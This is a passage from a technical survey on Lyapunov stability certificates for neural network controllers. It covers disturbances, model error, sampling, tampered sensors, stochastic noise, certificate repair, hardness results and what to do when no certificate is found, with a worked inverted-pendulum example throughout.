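Rounding also affects counterexamples. Earlier editions of VNN-COMP accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both answers could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers (VNN-COMP 2026) required the input to meet its constraints exactly and recomputed the network's output with one fixed program. If the output met its constraints only within 10⁻⁴, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not use the result to penalise a tool that had proved the property. For V = x² in the one-dimensional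 example, a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ on dV/dt would make every state with |x| below 0.007 look like a borderline counterexample.

Programming errors are a separate risk. In the competition, a tool loses 150 points for a wrong answer and earns 10 for a correct one. The organisers counted 955 wrong or unsupported answers from Agate, an early implementation, 94 from NeuralSAT, 58 from nnenum and one from α,β-CROWN, on SoundnessBench. Vibecheck had none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI wrote the code. These counts are lower limits, because the correct answer is usually unknown and a false proof is detected only if another tool finds a valid counterexample. The organisers eventually want to require each tool to output its proof so that a separate program can check it.

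## Model error, disturbances, sampling and tampered sensors

A Lyapunov proof covers only the equations for which someone checked the decrease condition. The real pendulum differs from those equations because draughts push it, its mass is not exactly 1 kg, its controller acts at intervals and its sensors make errors. The proof can include each difference as an extra term in dV/dt if the size of the difference has a known bound. V must then decrease even when the extra term takes its worst value.

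### A disturbing torque

The fuzzy controller, which has a certificate for V ≤ 4.70, cancels the nonlinearity of gravity. With an extra torque d, the pendulum therefore obeys

θ' = ω,  ω' = −2.19θ − 3.1ω + d.

For V = 5.29θ² + 2θω + ω², the slope in ω is 2(θ + ω), so

dV/dt = −4.38θ² − 4.2ω² + 2(θ + ω)d.

Let |x| be the state's distance from upright. Since |θ + ω| is at most 1.41|x|, dV/dt is at most −4.2|x|² + 2.83|x||d|, so V falls wherever |x| exceeds 0.67|d|.

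Every motion in the certified set therefore ends up in the smallest sublevel set that contains the ball of that radius, V ≤ 2.50d², where the tilt is at most 0.76|d| radians. The true limit on the final tilt is 0.46|d| radians, because this linear loop does not overshoot. At 0.5 newton-metres, the proven bound on the final tilt is 22 degrees, while the true limit is 13 degrees.

The guarantee on the whole set V ≤ 4.70 requires V to fall everywhere on the set's boundary, whose nearest point is 0.92 from upright. This condition holds for |d| up to 0.92/0.67, or about 1.37 newton-metres. Maximising V exactly over the states where it can rise, instead of using distances, raises the limit to 1.53 newton-metres. If the torque dies out, the bound shrinks with it and the pendulum converges to upright.

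Wei and colleagues apply the same idea to learned functions. Their condition is

∇V · f(x, π(x)) + |∇V G| ε(x) < 0  for |x| ≥ μ,

where the matrix G describes where the disturbance enters and ε(x) bounds its size at each state. For the pendulum, |∇V G| is 2|θ + ω|, as above. They trained a controller and a V for a pendulum of 1 kg and 1 m under a torque that oscillates with an amplitude of 0.1 newton-metres. They also counted the friction as part of the disturbance. Because the bound has no sign, their proof even covers friction that pushes the pendulum along.

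The certified set filled 72 to 75% of the region |θ| ≤ π, |ω| ≤ 3, compared with 23% for a linear-quadratic regulator and 29% for the method of Chang and colleagues. The hole around the upright position had a radius of 0.3, more than four times the 0.07 required with the quadratic V for a torque of 0.1. Checking the decrease condition took under a second for the pendulum, 8 minutes for a planar quadrotor and 9.5 hours for a robot arm with eight states.

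### Letting V rise by a limited amount

In discrete time, a more general condition replaces "V must fall" with a budget for each step:

V(x⁺) − V(x) ≤ s(d, y),

where y is an output that the designer wants to keep small. The function s is the *supply rate*, and a system that satisfies the inequality is *dissipative*. With s = 0, V may never rise, whatever the disturbance. With s = γ²|d|² − |y|², V may rise by up to γ²|d|² in a step, and adding up all steps gives

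Σ|y|² ≤ V(x₀) + γ²Σ|d|².

The total size of the output is then at most γ times that of the disturbance, apart from the effect of the starting state. A second condition must keep the next state inside the certified set for every allowed disturbance d, because the first condition covers only states in that set.

*Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training* (Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak, 2026) takes this approach. It studies two cases for a 0.15 kg pendulum on a 0.5 m rod, with a motor that can exert slightly more torque than gravity. In one, a disturbing torque reaches a tenth of the motor's limit. In the other, the delivered torque differs from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The table gives the certified areas in the plane of angle and speed.

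| Method | Disturbing torque | Uncertain motor |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix inequalities with sector bounds | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| Same controller and V, checked by α,β-CROWN | 8.2 | 6.0 |
| V trained, controller fixed | 10.8 | 7.1 |
| V and controller trained | 12.5 | 8.1 |

Most of the gain comes from the check rather than the training, because α,β-CROWN uses the exact sine and saturation instead of sector bounds. The last entry in the first column took 32 minutes and the last in the second took 115 minutes, while the matrix inequalities took two seconds.

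The gain bound in the first case is loose. Junnarkar and colleagues set γ to 100, so if the torque stays at its limit of 0.075 newton-metres, the bound allows a typical state size of 7.5, with angle and speed combined. For a lasting disturbance, the useful result is that motions stay in the certified set. If the disturbance dies out quickly enough to have a finite sum of squares, the inequality also shows that the pendulum returns to upright.

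The pendulum used in the other examples would fail the second test, because its controller needs at least 82% of the commanded torque to hold it up.

### Errors in the model

Suppose the true dynamics are f, the model is f̂, and someone has proved that |f − f̂| ≤ ε(x) throughout the region. The model error then acts as a disturbance of size at most ε(x), which the condition of Wei and colleagues covers. They stress that the guarantee is exactly as strong as the error bound, so if the bound holds with 95% confidence, the guarantee does too.

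How the error behaves near the target decides what the proof can claim. If it is proportional to the distance from upright, |d| ≤ L|x|, then for the fuzzy pendulum

dV/dt ≤ −(4.2 − 2.83L)|x|²,

and the pendulum still converges to upright for any L below 1.48. An error that does not vanish there, such as a constant bias in the motor, moves the equilibrium, and only ultimate boundedness remains.

Suppose, for example, that the designer had given the pendulum's two fuzzy rules triangular weights instead of the exact ones. The approximate model's gravity torque would then be wrong by up to 0.41|θ| for tilts up to 60 degrees. This error is well below 1.48|x|, so a proof for the approximate model with the same P would also hold for the true pendulum on the same set V ≤ 4.70.

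A designer can also check V for every value of an uncertain parameter, as in the sector-bound test with the pendulum's mass. *FI-ODE* (2022) did this for a segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that must balance, with errors of ±2% in each parameter. The certified controller kept all 1,000 trajectories from adversarially chosen starts inside its set, with both nominal and worst-case parameters. Another version of the controller was safe in every run with nominal parameters but failed when an adversary chose the parameters.

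### Models learned from data

The error bound is harder to get when the model comes from measurements, because each measurement gives the error at only one state and the error a little further away could be anything. In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove this for plans, which are fixed sequences of control inputs. They construct two smooth systems that agree at every measured state but differ at an unmeasured state that the plan passes through. The difference can be arbitrarily large, so a method that is correct for both systems must either refuse to certify the plan or return an unboundedly wide set of possible states. Their result is not about Lyapunov functions, but the decrease condition also depends on the model's error at unmeasured states.

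Analyses usually bound the model error between measured points with a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the error can change. If the measured error at a point is r, with noise up to σ, the error at distance h from that point is at most |r| + σ + Lh. With r = 0.1, σ = 0.05, L = 2 and h = 0.1, the bound is 0.35 newton-metres, and V falls for the fuzzy pendulum wherever |x| exceeds 0.24.

But L has to come from elsewhere, such as equations with bounded parameters. Huang and colleagues point out that data can refute a proposed L, if two measured errors differ by more than L allows, but can never establish it. In their experiments, methods calibrated on data sometimes kept giving narrow bounds after the true motion had left them, whereas their method did not certify plans that the data didn't support.

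Knowing the form of the equations is a stronger assumption, but it leaves only finitely many unknowns. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* assumes that f(x, u) = AZ(x, u), with known functions Z and an unknown matrix A. With exact measurements, as many suitable samples as there are functions in Z determine A. The levitated iron ball has six such functions, and its model came from 50 samples. If the measured rates of change contain errors, many matrices fit the data, and V must decrease for all of them. A single inequality guarantees this by adding two positive terms to the usual decrease condition. One grows with the error bound and the other with how poorly the data cover the current state. Training adjusts the balance between these terms along with the networks.

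For the pendulum, suppose only the coefficient w of gravity's torque, w sin θ, is unknown, and each measured acceleration may be wrong by up to 0.5. A measurement at 0.5 radians determines w to within 0.5/sin(0.5), or 1.04, which is within the certificate's tolerance of 1.48. Repeating the measurement at the same angle does not help if every reading can be wrong in the same direction. A measurement at 1 radian reduces the uncertainty to 0.59.

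All of this requires that the data come from the real machine. Digge, Vanelli and colleagues (2026) prove in *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* that, for linear systems, an attacker who falsifies the stored measurements can make every controller that stabilises the system described by the data destabilise the real one.

### Inputs held between samples

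A digital controller reads the state, computes an input and holds it until the next reading. The continuous-time proof for u = −12θ − 3ω assumes that the input follows the state at every instant. To see what the hold does near upright, take sin θ as θ and solve the equations exactly over one period T with u constant. The state at the next reading is

x(k+1) = (Φ − ΓK)x(k),  Φ = e^(AT),  Γ = ∫₀ᵀ e^(As)B ds,

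with A = [[0, 1], [9.81, −0.1]], B = [0, 1]ᵀ and K = (12, 3). The loop is stable if both eigenvalues of Φ − ΓK have magnitude below 1. The table compares the larger magnitude with the one that the forward Euler rule predicts.

| Period T | Exact | Forward Euler |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 s | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 s | 0.99 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 s | 1.15 | 0.61 |

The true loop loses stability at a sampling period T of about 0.71 seconds (0.67 without friction). Beyond that, the pendulum swings past upright by more each time, although the proof remains correct for the continuous-time loop. The Euler model stays stable up to 0.99 seconds, so at 0.8 seconds a discrete-time certificate for it would be valid but the pendulum would still fall over. Published certificates use much shorter periods, such as 0.01 seconds for Junnarkar and colleagues, at which the Euler model and the true loop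 nearly agree. The remaining difference is at most T²/2 times the largest second derivative of the state, and a proof can treat it as another disturbance.

The same V still falls from one reading to the next for sampling periods up to 0.55 seconds. That check uses the exact solution, which is rarely available for a nonlinear plant. A cruder argument treats the held input as the controller's formula applied to an old state. V keeps falling as long as the distance the state has moved since the last reading is less than 0.12 times its present distance from upright. Bounding how fast the state can move then gives a guaranteed period of 0.025 seconds, nearly thirty times shorter than the true limit. But this argument needs only bounds on slopes, so it also works for neural networks.

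A lost measurement lengthens the sampling period in the same way. *Inverting Self-Triggered Control* (2026) trained an adversary to block measurement updates when blocking does the most harm. In simulation, a planar quadrotor failed in every condition tested. The learned adversary needed about 0.65 seconds of blocking per failure, compared with 0.92 for regular blocking and 1.83 for a greedy strategy. A stability proof for a fixed sampling period does not cover such gaps, so the designer has to prove stability for the longest gap that can occur.

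### Errors in the measurements

If the sensors or an estimator give x + e instead of x, the controller applies π(x + e). If the controller is γ-Lipschitz, this input differs from π(x) by at most γ|e|. Designers can ensure this property in training. The fuzzy pendulum has γ = 12.4, so V decreases wherever |x| exceeds 8.3|e|, and the guarantee on V ≤ 4.70 holds for errors up to 0.11. A constant error of 1 degree in the angle makes the pendulum lean by 5.5 degrees, because the controller's torque of 12θ exceeds gravity's torque by only 2.19θ.

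*Lyapunov Neural ODE State-Feedback Control Policies* (2024) uses a uniform version of this bound, in which an error of size ε̄ raises dV/dt by at most Lε̄, with one constant L for the whole region. This is simple but loose near the target, where V is almost flat and an input error has little effect on it. *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2019) added a persistent perturbation to both the state equation and the measurement of a linear plant, so one analysis covered both.

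Speed is often the least reliable input to the controller, because many machines measure only position. Suppose the controller computes the pendulum's speed from the difference between two angle readings, each accurate to 0.001 radians. With readings 0.05 seconds apart, the speed can be wrong by 0.04 radians per second, and the total torque error is at most 0.13 newton-metres. This bound rises to 0.61 newton-metres at 0.01 seconds, and at 0.002 seconds it exceeds the limit of 1.37. Faster sampling therefore amplifies the sensor error, although it shortens the time for which the controller holds each torque.

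An observer estimates the state better by combining the measurements with a model, but bounding its estimation error requires a Lyapunov proof. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Provable Neural Network Observer for Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, train a network that estimates both the state and an unknown disturbance. Their proof assumes that the disturbance changes no faster than a bound M. The changing disturbance adds a term proportional to M times the error to the derivative of the Lyapunov function V, and that term outweighs the quadratic terms when the error is small. A disturbance that keeps changing therefore leaves a residual error, and a parameter of the observer controls its size.

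The training has two stages. The first penalises violations at sampled errors, and its guarantee covers neighbourhoods of the samples but covers the rest only with some probability. The second adjusts the weights until a matrix inequality holds, which extends the guarantee to all errors.

If the estimate converges, the pendulum does too, because the disturbance γ|e| goes to zero. The proof still has to cover the early phase, when the error may be larger than 0.11 and the state may leave V ≤ 4.70 before the estimate becomes accurate. A joint V for the state and the estimation error, like the one Yang and colleagues trained, handles both at once.

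### Tampered sensors

The proof for bounded measurement errors assumes the worst error at every state, so it also covers an attacker who chooses errors within the bound. Most learned controllers have no such proof, and researchers test them by searching for harmful errors instead.

Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, attacked controllers trained to respect safety limits. The attacker had only 20 recorded episodes of each controller behaving safely, and could neither inspect nor query the controller. The tests covered five simulated tasks, each with three limits on the observation error. In 12 of these 15 conditions, the attack caused more safety violations than every other method with the same access. In 7 of those 12, it also beat methods that could use the controller's internal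 estimates of reward and cost. Keeping a controller's weights secret therefore gives little protection against such attacks.

The oldest defence is *adversarial training*, which exposes the controller to perturbed measurements while it learns. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) traces it to work from 2017, and certifies a minimum level of performance under perturbation, which is a different guarantee from stability. Results with adversarial training vary. It gave Fan and colleagues inconsistent protection, while a penalty on how much the controller's output changes under a perturbed input reduced the violations. One would expect this from the theory, because the penalty acts on the same quantity as γ in the Lyapunov bound.

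The choice of adversary mattered more in wind farms. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) trained controllers and adversaries against each other. In the worst case, the resulting controller produced 8% more power than the baseline without steering, while the other two controllers produced 32% and 39% less.

Other defences try to recognise the attack. *ARMOR* (2025) trains a drone controller to infer from its sensor history what an attack is doing. The controller coped with unseen attacks on a single sensor but was much less reliable when several were attacked at once, and it was tested on one drone model in one simulator. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) combines a detector with a weighted average of the sensor readings that gives suspect sensors less weight. The detector is tuned to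 raise false alarms in fewer than 5% of attack-free cases, and the method assumes that it misses 30% of attacks. A Lyapunov proof for such a system would have to bound the error that gets through before the detector reaches a decision.

### Random noise

A hard bound on the noise can be very pessimistic, and for Gaussian noise none exists. The alternative is a statement about probability. For a system dx = f(x)dt + σ(x)dB, where B is Brownian motion, the expected rate of change of V is

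LV = ∇V · f + ½ tr(σᵀ V″ σ),

with V″ the matrix of second derivatives. The second term appears because random kicks raise a bowl-shaped function on average, even when they are equally likely in both directions.

If LV < 0 everywhere in the set V ≤ c except at the target, a motion from x₀ stays in the set and converges with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c. This holds because the expected value of V cannot rise, so V reaches c with probability at most V(x₀)/c. In *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems*, Su, De Sterck and Liu (2025) train a neural V with a stochastic version of Zubov's equation and check the condition with an SMT solver.

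Suppose the fuzzy pendulum's motor is noisy, with σ equal to 10% of the commanded torque. The noise adds σ², which is at most 1.53|x|², to the expected rate of change of V, written LV, so LV ≤ −2.67|x|². If the pendulum is released from rest at 0.3 radians, it converges with a probability of at least 90%. This lower bound falls to 72% at 0.5 radians and 9% at 0.9 radians, but the true probabilities may be much higher.

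The theorem requires the noise to vanish at the target. Noise of constant strength makes LV positive near upright, where V is close to its minimum. One can then prove only that the state probably reaches a small set around the target before it leaves a larger set. Constant Gaussian noise eventually drives the pendulum out of any bounded set.

### Repairing a certificate after deployment

Conditions also change after the controller is in use. If an added weight brings the pendulum's mass to 1.1 kg, the old V still decreases at every tilt up to 60 degrees, so the proof only needs rechecking. At 1.2 kg the check fails, although the controller still works. Replacing V with 2.91θ² + 2θω + ω² restores the proof, but the certified area shrinks from 7.1 to 4.8. Above 1.22 kg the controller is too weak to hold the pendulum up, and no V can prove stability until the controller's gains change.

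Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, follow a similar order for neural *barrier certificates*. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at most zero at the starting states and positive in the unsafe region, with a condition on each step that keeps B from becoming positive. It proves that the system avoids obstacles, but not that it converges. When a new obstacle appears, the method draws a box around it and keeps the old controller and certificate everywhere else. Inside the box, it first adjusts only the certificate by solving a linear program. If that fails, it adjusts the certificate and the controller together, and as a last resort it retrains both there.

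Two valid certificates do not always combine into a valid one, because a trajectory may enter the box with a low value of the old function and a high value of the new one. The method therefore computes which states can cross the edge of the box in each direction and checks that the combined certificate remains valid at these crossings.

On four benchmarks with five new obstacles, the repair succeeded every time and took tens of seconds on average. Retraining from scratch failed in most cases, and where it succeeded, the repair was 17.3 times as fast. The repaired controllers received 16.2% less reward than the originals. For a Lyapunov function, the corresponding condition would be that V does not increase when a trajectory crosses the edge of the box from one function to the other.

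## When no certificate is found

The pendulum's old Lyapunov function fails its check at both 1.2 kg and 1.25 kg, and the failure looks the same, even though another function works at 1.2 kg and none can at 1.25 kg. A search for V can fail because the loop is not stable, the family of candidate functions is too limited, the region is too large, or the program ran out of time.

### Finding the cause

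| Cause | Typical sign | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Loop not stable | Counterexamples return to the same states for every candidate | Rest states, eigenvalues, simulation |
| Family too poor | Simulated motions converge, but every candidate fails somewhere | Linear program on samples, or a larger family |
| Region too large | Counterexamples lie near the edge of the region | The same search on a smaller region |
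| Time ran out | Neither a counterexample nor a proof | More time, or training for tighter bounds |

The tests for instability take the least computation. For example, a second rest state in the region rules out every V there. A root finder that solves g(x) = 0 from many starting points usually finds such states quickly. The counterexamples from training are good starting points.

If V is a sum of fixed functions with unknown coefficients, such as a polynomial, one can also test the whole family of such functions. At any given state, both Lyapunov conditions are linear inequalities in the coefficients, so a linear program can check a few thousand states at once. If the program has no solution, no function in the family works on any region that contains those states. This test does not apply when V is a neural network, because the weights enter the conditions nonlinearly.

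A family can also contain valid functions that a search never finds. Liu and Fitzsimmons gave an example in their 2025 paper:

x₁' = −x₁³ + x₁⁵x₂,  x₂' = −x₂³ − x₁⁶.

For V = ax₁² + bx₂², the derivative contains the term 2(a − b)x₁⁶x₂. This term has the highest degree and changes sign with x₂, so V decreases everywhere only if a and b are exactly equal. With a = 1.01 and b = 1, V rises at the state (6, 6). With a = 1.001, V decreases at that state, and on the line x₁ = x₂ it starts to rise only at about 12.6. Each counterexample brings a and b closer together, but no finite number of counterexamples makes them equal. Liu and Fitzsimmons therefore derive such equalities algebraically before the search begins. Rounding the coefficients can also work.

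### Converse theorems

In the mid-1900s, mathematicians proved a series of *converse theorems*, which show that a stable system always has a Lyapunov function. If the equilibrium is asymptotically stable and the equations are smooth, a smooth V exists on the whole region of attraction. A failed search for a stable loop therefore never means that there is nothing to find. But the proofs build V from the system's own motions. When the motions converge fast enough, for example, one can take

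V(x) = ∫₀^∞ ‖x(t)‖² dt,

where x(t) is the motion that starts at x. Its derivative is −‖x‖². Evaluating V therefore requires the very solutions that Lyapunov's method avoids. Ahmadi and Parrilo (2013), in *Stability of Polynomial Differential Equations*, add that these theorems guarantee V only within very broad classes of functions, which a computer cannot search.

If a smooth Lyapunov function V exists, a valid neural one exists on any band between two positive levels c₁ and c₂ of V inside the region of attraction, although training may not find it. V decreases at some minimum rate in this band, so a network whose values and slopes are close enough to those of V also decreases there. A large enough network with smooth activations can come this close.

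### A stable system without a polynomial Lyapunov function

Amir Ali Ahmadi, Miroslav Krstic and Pablo Parrilo published this system in 2011:

x' = −x + xy,  y' = −y.

Let V = ln(1 + x²) + y², and write s for x²/(1 + x²), which lies between 0 and 1. Then

dV/dt = −2s + 2sy − 2y² = −2(y − s/2)² − 2s(1 − s/4),

which is negative everywhere except at the origin. V also grows without limit, so every motion converges to the origin.

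No polynomial can replace the logarithm, because x can become very large before a motion returns to the origin. While y is above 1, x grows. The motion from (10, 10) turns back near x = 8,100, far outside Hyperlyve's box. By then x² + y² has risen from 200 to about 66 million, while ln(1 + x²) + y² has fallen from 105 to 19. More generally, the motion from (k, k) passes through (e^(k−1), 1). The value of a polynomial V at (k, k) grows at most like a power of k. Because V must grow without limit, its value at (e^(k−1), 1) grows exponentially in k. For large enough k, V has therefore risen along the motion.

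*On Algebraic Proofs of Stability for Homogeneous Vector Fields* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2018) extended this argument to ratios of polynomials. The argument also excludes ReLU networks. A ReLU network is eventually linear along any straight line, so its values also grow exponentially in k at (e^(k−1), 1) but only linearly at (k, k).

In this case one can evaluate the integral from the converse theorem, because the solutions have a formula:

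V = y²/2 + x²(e^(2y) − 1 − 2y)/(4y²).

The factor e^(2y) accounts for the detours.

A sum-of-squares search for a global V therefore fails on this system at every degree. On a bounded region, even a quadratic function can work. For |x| ≤ 10, the function x² + 26y² decreases at every state other than the origin, because x²(y − 1) is never more than 25y² there. But its largest sublevel set in this strip reaches only |y| = 1.96, so it excludes the start (10, 10). Any forward invariant set that contains that point has to extend to x = 8,100.

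Yarbrough and colleagues tested Hyperlyve, which trains and verifies a ReLU function, and Fossil, which searches for polynomials, on this system over two boxes. With |x| and |y| up to 10, Hyperlyve took 8.3 seconds and Fossil took 11.6. With |x| up to 100, Hyperlyve took 19 seconds and Fossil timed out after an hour. The polynomial x² + 2,501y² meets both conditions on the wider box, so Fossil did not fail for lack of a valid polynomial.

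Ahmadi and Parrilo also give a system with a valid polynomial V for which the sum-of-squares program of the same degree has no solution. For homogeneous systems, in which every term has the same degree, they prove that some higher degree always succeeds if a polynomial V exists. They also conjectured that every stable homogeneous polynomial system has one. Liu and Fitzsimmons (2026), in *A Globally Asymptotically Stable Planar Homogeneous Polynomial Vector Field*, disproved this with a cubic system in the plane. In polar coordinates it is

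r' = r³(−1 + 5 cos 2θ),  θ' = r².

The state circles the origin. Its distance from the origin grows 34-fold during part of each turn but shrinks by a factor of about 535 over a full turn. The function r²e^(−5 sin 2θ) decreases steadily along trajectories and is a Lyapunov function, but no polynomial is, even close to the origin. A ratio of polynomials can also serve as a Lyapunov function, and Ahmadi and El Khadir prove that such a ratio exists for every asymptotically stable homogeneous system.

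### What the hardness results imply

A problem is *NP-hard* if a fast method for it would also give fast methods for a large class of puzzles and scheduling problems that have no known fast method. Ahmadi and Parrilo proved that deciding asymptotic stability is strongly NP-hard for cubic systems, where "strongly" means that the problem stays hard even if all the coefficients are small numbers. Their proof uses systems x' = −∇p(x), which always move downhill on a polynomial p whose terms all have degree four. Such a system is stable exactly when p is positive everywhere except at the origin. A logical puzzle can be written as a polynomial of this kind that is zero somewhere other than the origin exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Deciding whether a stabilising controller exists is also NP-hard. Detailleur and colleagues note that a single neuron in the loop is enough to make deciding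 stability NP-hard in general.

These results concern how the running time of methods that must handle every system grows with the number of states. They do not imply that any particular two-state pendulum is hard to analyse. Ahmadi and Parrilo point out that deciding exponential stability near the equilibrium is easy, because it depends only on the eigenvalues of the linearisation, and the computation grows with the cube of the number of states. The problem becomes difficult when the linearisation has eigenvalues on the imaginary axis, or when stability must be established over a region of definite size.

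For some classes of systems, no algorithm can decide stability in every case, however long it runs. Korda proved this in 2022 for linear plants with ReLU controllers. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (Korda, September 2026) proves it for equilibria of polynomial systems, even with only five states, settling a question Vladimir Arnold asked in 1976. The system in the proof imitates a simple computer and is stable exactly when the computer's program halts.

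Shevchenko, Liu and Liu (2026) show, in *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable*, that a program can test ratios of polynomials of increasing degree as candidate certificates and stop exactly when a homogeneous system is asymptotically stable. If the system is unstable, the program runs forever, and nobody can compute in advance how long to wait before concluding that it is unstable. The problem is undecidable for cubic systems with many states, but the smallest number of states for which this is true remains unknown.

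*The Global Asymptotic Stability Problem for Linear MPC Is Undecidable* (Löfberg, 2026) reached the same conclusion for model predictive control, which many neural controllers imitate. Take the plant x⁺ = 2Ax + u and a controller that minimises |u|² + |x⁺|² while keeping each coordinate of x⁺ between −1 and 1. The controller picks the allowed x⁺ closest to Ax, so the closed loop is x⁺ = sat(Ax), whose stability was already known to be undecidable. Another construction shows undecidability with only three states and six inputs.

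Checking a given V is a different problem from deciding stability. In November 2026, Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a ReLU function V for positivity and checking it for decrease are both co-NP-complete. A single state that violates either condition quickly refutes V, but no known method always proves a valid V in reasonable time. The hard part of the positivity check is finding the regions on which the network is linear, not evaluating V at their corners.

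### Growth with dimension, and how to avoid it

A grid with 20 boxes per coordinate has 400 boxes for two states, 64 million for six and about 4 × 10¹⁵ for twelve. Branch and bound avoids much of this splitting, but not enough, as the cart-pole's long check showed.

Systems with special structure can avoid this growth, including linear systems, mechanical systems whose energy serves as a Lyapunov function, and loops whose states never become negative. Loops made of weakly connected parts can also avoid it, because the proofs for the parts can be reused. Consider a row of pendulums, each with the controller −12θ − 3ω. A spring between each pair of neighbours exerts a torque of k times the difference between their angles. Let V be the sum of the quadratic functions of the single pendulums. Without the springs, V decreases on the set V ≤ 4.29 at a rate of at least 2.56 times the sum of all squared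 distances from upright. The springs can reduce this rate by at most 11.3k times the same sum. V therefore decreases on this set for any k below 0.22 newton-metres per radian, however many pendulums the row contains. A proof for stronger coupling needs to use the energy of the springs.

### What no continuous controller can do

Some searches fail because no controller of the chosen kind could succeed. The torque argument for the pendulum showed that a continuous controller that uses only the sine and cosine of the angle always leaves a second rest state. A more general argument also covers controllers that use the speed or have an internal memory. If every motion converged to upright, the motions would continuously shrink the circle of all angles at zero speed to a single point. This is impossible because the pendulum's state space is a cylinder when its angle lies on a circle, and a loop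 around a cylinder cannot shrink continuously to a point while staying on the cylinder.

With u = −12 sin θ − 3ω, the closed loop is ω' = −2.19 sin θ − 3.1ω, and its energy, ω²/2 + 2.19(1 − cos θ), never increases. By LaSalle's principle, every motion with energy below 4.38 converges to upright. A pendulum at rest in the hanging position has energy 4.38 and stays there, so no valid sublevel set can contain that position. Because this equilibrium is unstable, only a thin curve of starting states fails to converge to upright.

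In training, this appears as a region that stops growing, and larger networks or more samples help little. The counterexamples keep appearing near the same state, where the closed loop is almost at rest. If the controller is also trainable, the obstacle may move. For instance, adding the torque 1 − cos θ moves the second rest state from 180 to 131 degrees but does not remove it. A root finder finds such a state immediately, but simulations may miss it because motions that start near it still converge, though slowly. A pendulum released 1 degree from hanging takes about seven seconds to move the first radian.

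For some wheeled vehicles, continuous control fails even close to the target. A two-wheeled robot with position (x, y) and heading φ obeys

x' = v cos φ,  y' = v sin φ,  φ' = w,

where the controller chooses the speed v and the turning rate w. The robot can reach any position and heading by manoeuvring, as a driver does when parking. But Roger Brockett proved in 1983 that no smooth controller that depends only on the state can make a given parking position asymptotically stable, and the result also holds for continuous controllers.

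Brockett's condition is that the right-hand side of the equations must be able to take every small value, in every direction, for states near the target and small inputs. A stable loop must meet this condition because, under a small constant push, V still falls on the boundary of a small sublevel set, so motions that start inside stay inside. A continuous flow that stays inside such a ball-like set must have a rest state there. At this rest state the loop's velocity cancels the push, so the equations must be able to produce that velocity. The robot fails the condition because it cannot produce a purely sideways velocity near the target. That would need w = 0, v cos φ = 0 and v sin φ ≠ 0, which requires a heading of 90 degrees, far from the target's φ = 0.

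In this case a smaller region does not help, because counterexamples appear arbitrarily close to the target. A designer can spot the problem early by linearising the loop. Both v and sin φ are zero at the target, so the slopes of v sin φ are zero there for every differentiable controller, and A has an eigenvalue of zero. The vehicles in the path-following examples avoid the problem because they drive at constant speed and only have to steer. To park the robot, a designer can use a controller that depends on time, so that the robot manoeuvres back and forth, or one that switches abruptly between modes.

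### Proving that a loop is not stable

A Lyapunov-like function V can also prove that the equilibrium at the origin is not globally asymptotically stable. If V never increases along any motion, and V(z) < V(0) at some state z, then the motion from z can never reach or approach the equilibrium, because V would have to rise on the way.

The weak pendulum controller −5 tanh(2.4θ + 0.6ω) is an example. The energy from the LaSalle argument never increases, and it is zero at upright. For a pendulum at rest at 1 radian, it is

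2.08 ln cosh(2.4) − 9.81(1 − cos 1) = 3.57 − 4.51 = −0.94,

so a pendulum released there does not return to θ = 0. The test refutes only global stability, and this loop still recovers from small tilts.

Liu and Fitzsimmons automated the test with an SMT solver in their 2025 paper. They generated 100 random polynomial systems for each size, excluding those whose eigenvalues already showed instability, and gave the solver one second per system. The program proved 58 of the quadratic systems with eight states not globally stable, in 0.3 seconds on average, and 25 of the cubic ones. Without the algebraic step that fixes some of the coefficients first, every run timed out. The program proved almost none of the random systems stable, so it can be better to spend the first few seconds trying to refute stability than looking for a proof.

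### Working without a full proof

A smaller region is often enough. If the pendulum always starts from rest at a tilt of at most 10 degrees, the set V ≤ 0.17 contains every starting state and has a twenty-fifth of the area of the ellipse V ≤ 4.29. A quadratic V from the linearised loop usually certifies a region of this size in seconds, even when the search for a large neural V has failed.

A designer can also keep the learned controller and switch to a certified one near the target. For the pendulum, a supervisor could switch to −12θ − 3ω as soon as V drops below 4. With a strong enough motor, the certificate for V ≤ 4.29 then guarantees convergence. The gap between 4 and 4.29 keeps small measurement errors from switching the controllers back and forth. Because the switch is abrupt, the obstacle for continuous controllers on the circle does not apply to the combination. It is still unproved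 that every motion reaches V ≤ 4, but simulation can test this finite-time claim better than a claim about all future time.

If that also fails, a precise statement of the tests is more useful than the word "stable". For example, the designer could write, "We drew 10,000 starting states at random from |θ| ≤ 1 and |ω| ≤ 2 and simulated each for 20 seconds. All of them ended within 0.01 of upright." With 95% confidence, at least 99.97% of starts drawn in the same way would do so. This bound applies only to the model, distribution of starts and 20-second period tested. The simulations don't rule out a second rest state, so the designer should also report the result of a root search.
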